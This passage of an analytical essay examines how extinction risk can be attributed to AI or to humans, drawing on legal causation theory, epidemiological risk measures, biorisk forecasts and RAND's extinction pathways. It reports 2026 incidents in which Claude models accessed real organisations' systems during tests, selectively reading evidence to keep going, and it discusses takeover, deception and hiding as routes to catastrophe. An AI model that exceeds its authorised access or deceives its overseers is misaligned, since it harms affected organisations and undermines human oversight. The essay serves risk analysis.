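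TASRA has a different weakness. Its questions are about an AI system's creators, who are often not its users. If a sect kills everyone with the help of a general-purpose model, the sect intended harm but the company that built the model did not. Strict answers to the questions would put this case under willful indifference or one of the categories for unexpected harm. Yet Critch and Russell's discussion of criminal weaponisation includes criminals who repurpose other people's technology. The 2025 tree avoids this problem because it counts anyone's intent to kill.

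Misuse is the easiest kind of harm to classify in the wider literature too. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks that researchers have described, codes each risk by who or what causes it and whether the harm is intentional. Its entries on misuse consistently describe humans acting intentionally. Among its entries on risks from interactions between several AI systems, the most common combination of cause and intent accounts for only 32%.

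### Six degrees of delegation

When someone uses a simple weapon, the same person usually wants the harm, knows what will happen and can stop it. With AI, these may not all be true of the same person. The table describes six cases that end in human extinction. In most of them, people do less of the work or take less of the initiative than in the case before.

| What the AI does | Who intends to kill | Who could stop it | Who knows what will happen |
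|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | The person who asks | The person | The person, while the AI may see only a harmless request |
| Carries out some steps of a person's plan | The person | The person | The person, while the AI may know only its own part |
| Plans and does everything after a person sets a lethal aim | The person, and the AI if it adopts the aim | The person, if there is time and the AI obeys | The person knows the aim and the AI knows the method |
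| Pursues a lesser aim, such as winning a war, by methods that kill everyone | The person intends enemy deaths, and the AI may intend the rest | Perhaps nobody once the AI has acted | Perhaps only the AI |
| Acts alone after a person releases it with a destructive aim | The person and the AI | Nobody after the release | The person knows the aim but not how events will unfold |
| Persuades a person to act | The AI, and the person if persuaded to kill | The person, until the act | The AI, and the person if it has been honest |

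"Misuse" clearly fits the cases where the AI answers a question or carries out steps. It also fits when a person sets a lethal aim and leaves the planning to AI, but it then describes much less of what happened, because the AI made every decision except that one, perhaps including some the person could not have understood. Forecasters would blame the person if they attribute an extinction to whoever wanted it, but could blame the AI if they attribute it to whoever carried it out.

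If a government asks an AI only to win a war and the AI causes human extinction, "misuse" doesn't accurately describe the extinction, because the government intended harm but not extinction. A definition that uses transferred intent would still attribute the extinction to states and count it as intentional killing by humans. Ord's category would probably include it as a failure of alignment, since the AI did something its users did not want.

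The classification also depends on whether the lesser aim involved any killing. Geoffrey Hinton gave the example of an AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and decides to get rid of people. No human intended to kill anyone, so there is no human intent to transfer. The case belongs under AI if the system intends the deaths, and under unintentional omnicide if they are a side effect. A military AI and a climate AI could reason the same way and kill everyone by the same method, but fall into different categories because of their original instructions.

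Releasing an AI to cause destruction is misuse, even if nobody can stop the system afterwards. It isn't necessarily loss of control, because the AI is doing what the person who released it wanted. If that person changes their mind the next day, tries to stop the system and can't, the case becomes loss of control as well, although nothing about the AI has changed. A forecaster who treats misuse and loss of control as mutually exclusive has to assign this case to one of them or risk counting the same extinction twice.

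Persuasion reverses the usual roles, because the AI uses the person. If the AI deceives someone into a fatal act that seems harmless, the person does not intend to kill, and the tree assigns the extinction to AI. If the AI instead convinces someone that humanity should die, the person does intend to kill, and the first-match rule assigns the extinction to individuals. This is the hardest result of the published order to defend, because the idea, the plan and the choice of accomplice might all have come from the AI.

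### Whether a free human act breaks the causal chain

In the 2025 tree, a human intent to kill takes priority wherever it appears in the sequence of events. In law, it matters more who acted last. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in a 1959 book that a free and deliberate human act can break the causal chain between earlier events and a harm. As Honoré summarised the view in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, if someone later intervenes in order to bring the harm about, the earlier act is a condition of the harm but not its cause.

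In Honoré's example, a person wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the obstruction caused the injury. If a passer-by deliberately throws the walker in, it seems natural to blame the passer-by, even though the walker would have been somewhere else without the obstruction. An AI model that gives a group the design for a weapon resembles the blocked path, and the group resembles the passer-by. On this view, the group caused the extinction, although the model passes the but-for test.

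One argument for drawing the line there is that people need to be able to call their actions their own, and they couldn't if everyone who made a necessary contribution had an equal claim to those actions. A student couldn't pass an exam without parents, teachers and doctors, but the success is still the student's. The same is true of failures and crimes.

In English and American law, a later act breaks the chain of causation only under certain conditions. *Causation in the Law*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that replaced Honoré's, lists them. The later actor must contribute significantly to the harm and be highly culpable, usually by acting intentionally but sometimes by acting recklessly. The actor must act voluntarily and without coercion, and must be a responsible adult, which excludes, for example, people who are very young or insane. The actor's motive must not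 have come from the person who acted earlier.

Courts developed these conditions for human defendants, but they also give sensible results when the earlier actor is an AI system. A terrorist who asks a model a question meets all of them, so the causal chain breaks and the terrorist is the cause. Someone an AI has deceived isn't culpable enough to break the chain. Someone an AI has persuaded to kill is culpable, but got the motive from the AI, so the AI's contribution still counts. That seems better than attributing the whole extinction to individuals.

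The AI can also be the later actor. If a person releases a system to kill everyone, the system's many decisions don't make the person any less of a cause, because the motive came from the person. The law has a maxim that no harm is too remote if someone intended it. The case of the government that wanted only to win a war is harder, because the AI itself decided to kill everyone.

English lawyers have applied these ideas to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted a legal statement on non-deliberate AI harms for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it in July 2026. According to Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement compares AI developers to knife manufacturers. A manufacturer knows that criminals may misuse its knives, but a criminal's independent decision to do so will usually break the chain of causation. A developer might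 still be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

According to the statement, it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable when an AI acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. AI has no legal personality in England, so a court cannot hold the system itself liable and has to find a responsible person or company. English law would therefore most readily hold an AI's makers or operators responsible for the same harms that a forecaster would most readily attribute to the AI. A forecaster who has to attribute a harm to either people or AI can't simply copy the legal verdict, because a court chooses only among people and companies.

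Critics of Hart and Honoré think the conditions for breaking a causal chain are too vague to settle disputed cases. They also object to inferring responsibility for a harm from its best explanation. When a careless driver injures someone and a hospital then gives the wrong treatment, these critics would rather ask who should bear the risk of medical mistakes than whether the mistake was abnormal enough to break the chain. A related theory limits responsibility to the kinds of harm that made the original act risky. Honoré points out that the result then depends heavily on how one describes the risk. If someone blocks a path beside a canal, the risk might be that people will fall into the canal, or that they will end up in it for any reason. Similarly, misuse falls within the risk of releasing a powerful model if the risk is that the model will help to kill people, but not if the risk is that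 it will malfunction.

The other main reply appeals to foreseeability. If a developer could see that someone would probably misuse a model, the fact that a criminal acted last seems a poor excuse. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, makes a similar argument about autonomous AI agents in American negligence law. He argues that much of their unpredictability comes from developers' own design choices, such as favouring performance over systems that people can understand. This is his answer to developers who may claim that nobody could have predicted exactly how an agent hurt someone. He wants courts to treat it as foreseeable that agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.

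His proposal mainly concerns whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. He would still have proximate cause examined case by case, so a criminal's free choice could break the chain of causation. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom Abungu discusses, would apply a broad idea of foreseeability to proximate cause as well, holding developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk.

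Foreseeability is a good reason to hold developers responsible for some misuse, but foreseeable misuse is still misuse, not AI acting on its own. Honoré calls foreseeability a non-causal criterion that can apply only to human conduct. A forecaster can think that a company should have foreseen a sect's attack and still class the extinction as misuse. Under a rule that free human acts break the chain of causation, an estimate of extinction from AI would exclude nearly all misuse. Under the but-for test, it would include any misuse that could not have succeeded without AI.

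### Structural causes and harm that nobody intends

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that sorting risks into accidents and misuse tends to focus on the final step, meaning the person who misused a system or the system that misbehaved. This can draw attention away from what made a disaster likely. Technology can also cause harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables required countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which, on one prominent interpretation, helped turn a crisis into a huge war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

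AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. Governments hide some of their nuclear weapons so that they can retaliate after an attack. If AI made those weapons easier to find, even a government with purely defensive motives might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war might be fought without any AI systems. Critch and Tsimerman's tree would put it under states, because leaders decided to kill, and AI's contribution would not appear in the classification. AI also would not pass the but-for test merely because it had raised the risk of war.

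Incentives can also cause what looks like a simple malfunction. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers, who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

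Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. They intend this structural perspective to complement the misuse and accident perspectives. Their argument doesn't justify adding a "structural" share to separate shares for misuse and accidents, because a terrorist attack or a malfunction can have structural causes too. A forecaster who added one anyway would need another rule to avoid counting some cases twice.

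Gradual disempowerment is the clearest case in which nobody intends harm. Humanity slowly loses control of systems it depends on, such as the economy, politics and culture. Critch and Tsimerman take the idea from a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Critch and Russell's story of the "production web" illustrates how it might happen. Companies adopt AI tools that recommend better business decisions, then let the tools replace managers and eventually almost all workers. Living standards rise at first. Firms that keep humans in charge cannot compete, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until together they can produce everything they need without humans.

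Their objectives, which the AI tools learned by imitating business leaders, are roughly profit, size, market share and status. Nothing in those objectives protects people once the companies no longer need human customers or workers. By the time people agree there is a problem, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The story has a small real precedent in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and erased more than 1 trillion dollars from the US stock market within minutes, though people intervened and reversed the damage.

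Misuse does not fit this story, because no one wants the harm. Loss of control fits in that people can't stop the companies, but each system may have done roughly what its owner asked, so it is hard to say whose wishes it defied. Ord's category could still include the extinction, since the companies' objectives, taken together, no longer align with human survival.

Even here, the last step can change the classification. Critch and Russell describe two versions of the worst ending, both following the same decades of events. In one, humanity dies before it can organise a defence, which would count as unintentional under the 2025 tree. In the other, people and the automated companies go to war. If the companies' AI systems then set out to kill their opponents, the omnicide is intentional and belongs under AI.

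### Two events of 2026

Two events in 2026 can be used to test these categories. Neither came close to causing extinction. Both left survivors and records and were investigated, but people still disagreed about what to blame.

The first was the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation put the toll at 123 children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites the UN and Iranian officials, who counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from Palantir, to help select targets.

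Former military officials blamed humans, not AI, pointing to old data that people had supplied to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought AI was not the main problem. But the Pentagon's investigators found that heavy dependence on AI contributed, along with faulty intelligence and dated imagery, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Officials said some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to check targets.

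Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. A UN-backed mission blamed the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it had committed a war crime. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, the US denied this.

According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. That warning might have prevented the strike. The military says that humans kept the final authority over targets, and reporting has not established that an AI system chose the school independently. So the people who made the decision intended the strike and had control over it, but apparently did not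 know what the analyst had recorded elsewhere in the same organisation.

The strike is easy to classify under Critch and Tsimerman's tree. The military intended to kill people at what it took to be a military site, that intent transfers to the children, and the case therefore falls under states. "Misuse" is a poor description if the military did not intend to hit a school, and no AI escaped anyone's control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach explains more, because the rushed schedule, the staff cuts and the misplaced trust in software all made a mistake more likely. It is unclear whether the strike passes the but-for test for AI. The outdated record did not come from Maven, and people could have acted on it without any AI. But AI helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and at a slower pace somebody might have looked at this one more carefully.

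The other event was a series of incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had left the models connected. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) again attributed the models' internet access to the misconfiguration.

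In September Anthropic changed its assessment. It added a fourth incident and, after studying the original three in more depth, judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. It found that the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and that they recklessly kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

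Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which makes the misconfiguration a but-for cause. The models' behaviour is probably one too, since a model that stopped on seeing signs of the real internet would have done little or no damage. Under the but-for test, it is therefore correct to blame both the human error and the AI, and choosing between them would require a rule for identifying the principal cause.

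Misuse does not apply, because the testers wanted an attack on a simulated target, not on real companies. The closest delegation case is the one where a person sets a limited aim and an AI pursues it by unacceptable means. But the 2025 tree has no category for a reckless AI. If a system killed everyone while single-mindedly pursuing a task, without intending any deaths, the omnicide would count as unintentional and not under AI. To get the tree's total for AI acting on its own, a reader would have to add those cases from the unintentional category.

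Anthropic's revision also shows that rules that depend on whether a system was aligned are hard to apply in practice. A forecaster using such a rule would probably have excluded the three incidents disclosed in July on the first account and included them on the September account, although the incidents themselves had not changed. The revision took weeks of work, including experiments on the models and analysis of their internal activity. Because Anthropic was judging its own products, it also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A forecast about unaligned AI is therefore partly a guess about what such an investigation would find.

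## How much AI adds: decisive cause or minor contributor

All the rules described so far give a yes-or-no answer to whether AI caused the extinction. That answer leaves out how much AI contributed, which can vary widely. AI might make possible an attack that nobody could otherwise attempt, or it might slightly raise the odds of one that would probably have succeeded anyway.

Epidemiologists, who study what causes disease in whole populations, measure such differences by comparing the probability of a harm with and without a cause. Let p₁ be the probability with the cause and p₀ the probability without it. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀, and the relative risk, RR, is p₁ / p₀. The attributable fraction is the share of the risk that would disappear if someone removed the cause:

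(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (RR − 1) / RR.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening without AI and a 4% chance with it. The risk difference is 3 percentage points, the relative risk is 4 and the attributable fraction is 75%.

A high attributable fraction doesn't imply a large danger. If AI raises one risk from 0.001% to 0.01% and another from 10% to 15%, it accounts for 90% of the smaller risk and a third of the larger one, but adds more than 500 times as much probability to the larger one.

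### The probability that AI was necessary

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that a harm would not have happened without a cause, given that both occurred. This is a probabilistic version of the but-for test. They also worked out when a figure like the 75% can correctly be read, after a disaster, as the chance that the disaster would not have happened without AI.

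The probability of necessity equals the attributable fraction if the cases with and without the cause don't differ in other ways that affect the harm (no confounding), and if the cause never prevents a harm that would otherwise have happened.

AI probably violates the no-prevention condition, since systems that could help someone make a pathogen could also help others find a vaccine. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, disaster occurs in 10 without AI and in 40 with it. If AI prevents 5 of the original 10 disasters and causes 35 new ones, it is necessary for 35 of the 40, or 87.5%, but the attributable fraction is still 75%. Tian and Pearl show that when there is no confounding, the attributable fraction is a lower bound on the probability of necessity.

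In this example, the chance of a disaster that would not have happened without AI is 3.5%, but AI raises the total chance of disaster by only 3 points. A forecaster could easily confuse these two quantities. A but-for estimate counts only the disasters AI causes, while the risk difference also subtracts the ones it averts. If AI became very good at preventing wars and pandemics, a but-for estimate could be high even though AI had made humanity safer overall.

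Confounding can cause larger errors. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who received the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 who did not, so the attributable fraction is only 12.5%. Among 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of those 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

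The numbers are contrived, as Tian and Pearl acknowledge, but the warning applies to AI. A country or decade with more AI will also differ from one with less in many other ways, such as wealth, laboratories and rivalries. Nobody can run a trial comparing worlds with and without AI, so any attributable fraction for AI depends on a judgement about what the world would be like without it.

Courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as enough for legal responsibility. At 2, the attributable fraction is 50%, so a higher relative risk makes it more likely than not that the cause was necessary. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative when there is no confounding, because the probability of necessity can exceed 50% even at a lower relative risk.

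### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The best-known figures for AI's contribution to a large disaster come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), which the Forecasting Research Institute released in July 2025. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of virology expertise.

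The risk difference is 1.2 percentage points a year and the relative risk is 5, so the attributable fraction is 80%. However, 0.3% was the experts' forecast for the world as they expected it to be, not for a world without AI. It already included some chance that models would reach the stated skill. If that chance was 10%, and q is the risk without the skill, then

0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × q,

which gives q ≈ 0.17%. The relative risk would then be 9 and the attributable fraction 89%. This is only a rough correction, because medians don't have to fit together as one person's probabilities do.

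On the other hand, the extra 1.2 points could overstate the effect of the tested skill. Forecasters who learn that a model has passed a hard test also learn that AI is advancing faster than they expected, and they may raise their estimates partly because of other things they associate with rapid progress.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5% a year.

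A later survey found a lower risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the outcome was slightly broader and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people's forecasts about a hypothetical AI skill are a poor guide to what they will believe once the skill exists.

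The survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

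The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are far weaker than those available now, so it provides little evidence about how much current systems would help. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without. Their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if the models again made no large difference. The attributable fraction is therefore 57%, well below the 80% from the earlier study. A fivefold improvement in novices' success only about doubled the forecast risk, presumably because laboratory skill is only one obstacle to causing an epidemic.

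*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately estimates the risk from terrorists acting alone. If AI greatly widens the pool of capable people, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, so AI would account for 83% of the risk. The paper equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic.

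None of these fractions can be applied to extinction. Two million people are about one in 4,000 of the world's population, and 100,000 are about one in 80,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe has to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. The epidemics that AI makes possible may be more or less likely than other epidemics to do this.

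Suppose AI raises the risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, so that 80% of the risk is attributable to AI. If the added epidemics are just as likely as the others to end in extinction, the share of extinction risk attributable to AI is also 80%. If they are a tenth as likely, perhaps because AI mostly helps novices, that share falls to 29%. If they are ten times as likely, because AI enables attacks beyond anyone's present ability, it rises to 98%. The epidemic forecasts give no way to choose between these cases.

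### AI as a risk factor

AI can also raise the probability of extinction without contributing to the means of killing. Toby Ord calls such an indirect contributor a risk factor. His leading example is a war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but could encourage states to build worse weapons and stop them from cooperating against other dangers. He measures a risk factor's contribution as a risk difference, meaning how much lower total existential risk would be without it.

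AI could in turn be a risk factor for war. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, have described ways in which AI might lead to a major war, though they think it probably won't. As an invented example, suppose AI raises the chance of a great-power war this century from 20% to 25%, and one such war in 100 ends in extinction. AI then adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and its attributable fraction for extinction through war is 20%. If AI never prevents a war, four out of five extinctions through war would have happened without it. An observer could not tell which, so the but-for test would be almost impossible to apply to any one case, but the risk difference would still be well defined.

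Contributions measured this way overlap. The same 0.05 points would disappear if AI did not raise the chance of war or if great powers never fought, so adding AI's contribution to war's would count those points twice.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how this affects estimates of AI's share of all risk. In May and June, the institute's panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The institute also computed each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median ratio was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

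The experts' reasons show that they disagreed about attribution. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while those who gave low shares thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. Someone who believes that computers will be involved in every future war can report a high share without believing that AI makes war more likely.

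Comparing total risk in the two scenarios avoids this problem. With slow progress, the median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. Rapid progress would then raise total risk from about 7% to 15%, accounting for a little over half of the risk in the rapid scenario. This calculation combines medians that may come from different people. It also measures the effect of faster progress rather than the effect of AI as such, because the slow scenario includes AI too.

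### RAND's three pathways to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2025, is the study that looks most directly at what AI would have to contribute. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and left aside whether it would try.

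Vermeer's team identified four things that such an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died.

An AI without all four would fail, in their view, although developers might create one that had them, perhaps unintentionally. They also concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the scenarios unless some actor deliberately sought it. That actor need not be an AI, so for each pathway it matters whether AI is the agent, choosing and carrying out the killing, or an amplifier that makes humans more dangerous.

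RAND considered three ways AI could contribute to nuclear war: governments could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who decide, or it could take control of weapons without permission. AI is clearly the agent only in the third case. Vermeer's team at RAND found no plausible way for any of the three to cause extinction. Even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads were fired, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. On this account, AI's direct contribution to extinction through nuclear war is close to zero, whoever starts the war. But RAND acknowledged, in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, that the survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so AI could still be a risk factor.

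Vermeer's team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer wrote that pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an attacker would have to find and kill them afterwards.

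AI's role could change in the course of such an attack. RAND thought it plausible that various human actors could attack with a novel pathogen in the future, which would make AI an amplifier in the early stages. Hunting down survivors while society collapses is a different task, because human attackers might be dead or unable to travel by then, whereas an AI that could operate without human maintainers might continue. If only AI could finish the killing, its attributable fraction might be small for the epidemic but near 100% for extinction. At present, though, the electricity and data centres that AI depends on would almost certainly fail before it could finish.

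The climate pathway came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer said ordinary global warming would not cause extinction because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but wrote that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. An AI might organise and conceal the production, but a determined government might manage that without AI. The existence of a way to kill everyone therefore doesn't establish that AI adds much to the risk.

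The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks, rejected RAND's approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers could think of. Its more important objection was that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control in a similar way, the Observatory argued, could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

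The Dutch example shows that control can require few deaths, but it is not evidence that extinction would follow, because the occupiers then kept most of their subjects alive. Still, the objection weakens RAND's finding considerably, because communities in hiding are a serious obstacle to a sudden attack but much less of one to a ruler with centuries to find them. The objection also makes attribution simpler. If AI first takes control and later kills everyone, AI is the cause, and the estimate does not depend on whether it uses a virus or a gas.

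### Dividing the credit between humans and AI

When two causes amplify each other, their attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%, as they do in Williams and colleagues' forecasts. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, and at 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material. Removing the AI skill would bring the risk back to 0.3%, so the skill accounts for 76% of the 1.25%. Adding both measures would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, so their absence accounts for 68%, which brings the total to 144%.

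The sum is correct, because either change would prevent many of the same epidemics, but it makes dividing a total risk into shares awkward. In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method for the similar problem of dividing the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. His method adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each the average of what it adds across those orders.

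Suppose that human intent to kill everyone would produce a 0.2% risk of extinction without AI, that AI would produce no risk without human intent, and that the two together produce a risk of 1.0%. Removing AI would lower the risk by 0.8 points and removing human intent would lower it by 1.0, so the but-for test credits them with 1.8 points of a 1.0-point risk. Shapley's method gives this result:

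| Order | Added by human intent | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human intent, then AI | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| AI, then human intent | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The shares add up to 1.0. Human intent's share includes the 0.2 points it produces alone. The remaining 0.8, which arises only when human intent and AI combine, is divided between them.

The obvious objection to such shares is that they have no practical use. AI's share in this example is 0.4 points, but removing AI would lower the risk by 0.8, and any action on AI that lowered it by exactly 0.4 would do so by coincidence. In the epidemic forecasts, a government deciding whether to require safeguards needs to know that they would remove 0.85 points. If the safeguards would do nothing in a world without the AI skill, Shapley's method would attribute only 0.425 points to their absence. A government that compared this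 share with the cost of the safeguards would undervalue them by half.

The shares also depend on how one lists the contributors. If the attack needs two people, and neither could do anything without the other, counting them separately makes human intent two contributors. AI then adds 0.8 points only when it comes last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its share falls from 0.4 to about 0.27, even though the attack and its probability are the same as before. Each person gets about 0.37.

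Defenders of the method can reply that some practical questions require dividing a fixed total. Companies and governments might have to share the cost of a compensation fund, or a statistician might need categories of risk that add up to 100%. In these cases, but-for contributions would add up to 1.8 points of damage when only 1.0 exists. Shapley shares add up to the correct total, and contributors that add the same amount in every combination get equal shares.

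That reply works for dividing bills if everyone agrees on who the contributors are, but it doesn't make a Shapley share a good estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. In this example, 0.4% is neither the chance that AI kills everyone nor the amount by which AI raises the risk, though a reader would probably take it for one of them.

### Many small contributions

AI may also contribute through many separate harms, none of which could cause extinction alone. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "accumulative" risks from "decisive" ones, which are abrupt, large-scale events such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Her term "decisive" describes how suddenly the catastrophe happens, not whether AI was the decisive cause. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

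Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and governments everywhere watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, because a struggling economy has less money for security and people who trust nothing are hard to organise. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor.

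The triggering event might have nothing to do with AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance this century of a severe shock, such as a natural pandemic or a financial collapse. A healthy society would have a 0.5% chance of failing to survive it, and one weakened by AI would have a 5% chance. AI then raises the risk of a fatal collapse from 0.1% to 1%. AI's attributable fraction is 90%, although AI had no effect on the shock. A judge who had to name a principal cause might well choose the shock, and so leave nearly all of AI's contribution out of the estimate.

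Ord's definition of the outcome could also exclude such cases. Kasirzadeh quotes him as limiting the word "catastrophe" to a single decisive event, rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Read literally, this excludes a long decline with no clear turning point, though a collapse with a sudden trigger might still qualify.

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales develops a similar idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He uses "polycrisis" for a set of harms whose interactions make the whole much worse than the sum of its parts. He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that those harms will interact, and that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He assumes that power stays divided among many humans and institutions, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that nobody builds an AI with insatiable goals. His argument therefore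 doesn't depend on the assumptions behind most stories of AI takeover.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, where Bales argues that some harms damage society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in the UK, where its peaks left health services with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can protect themselves may see no urgent need to act, and disinformation can prevent everyone else from agreeing on what is wrong.

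If he is right, forecasters who estimate each harm separately and add up the results will get too low a total. Suppose disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks would each add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of collapse alone, but all three together would add 1 point. The separate estimates add up to 0.3 points because they leave out the 0.7 points that come from interactions between the harms.

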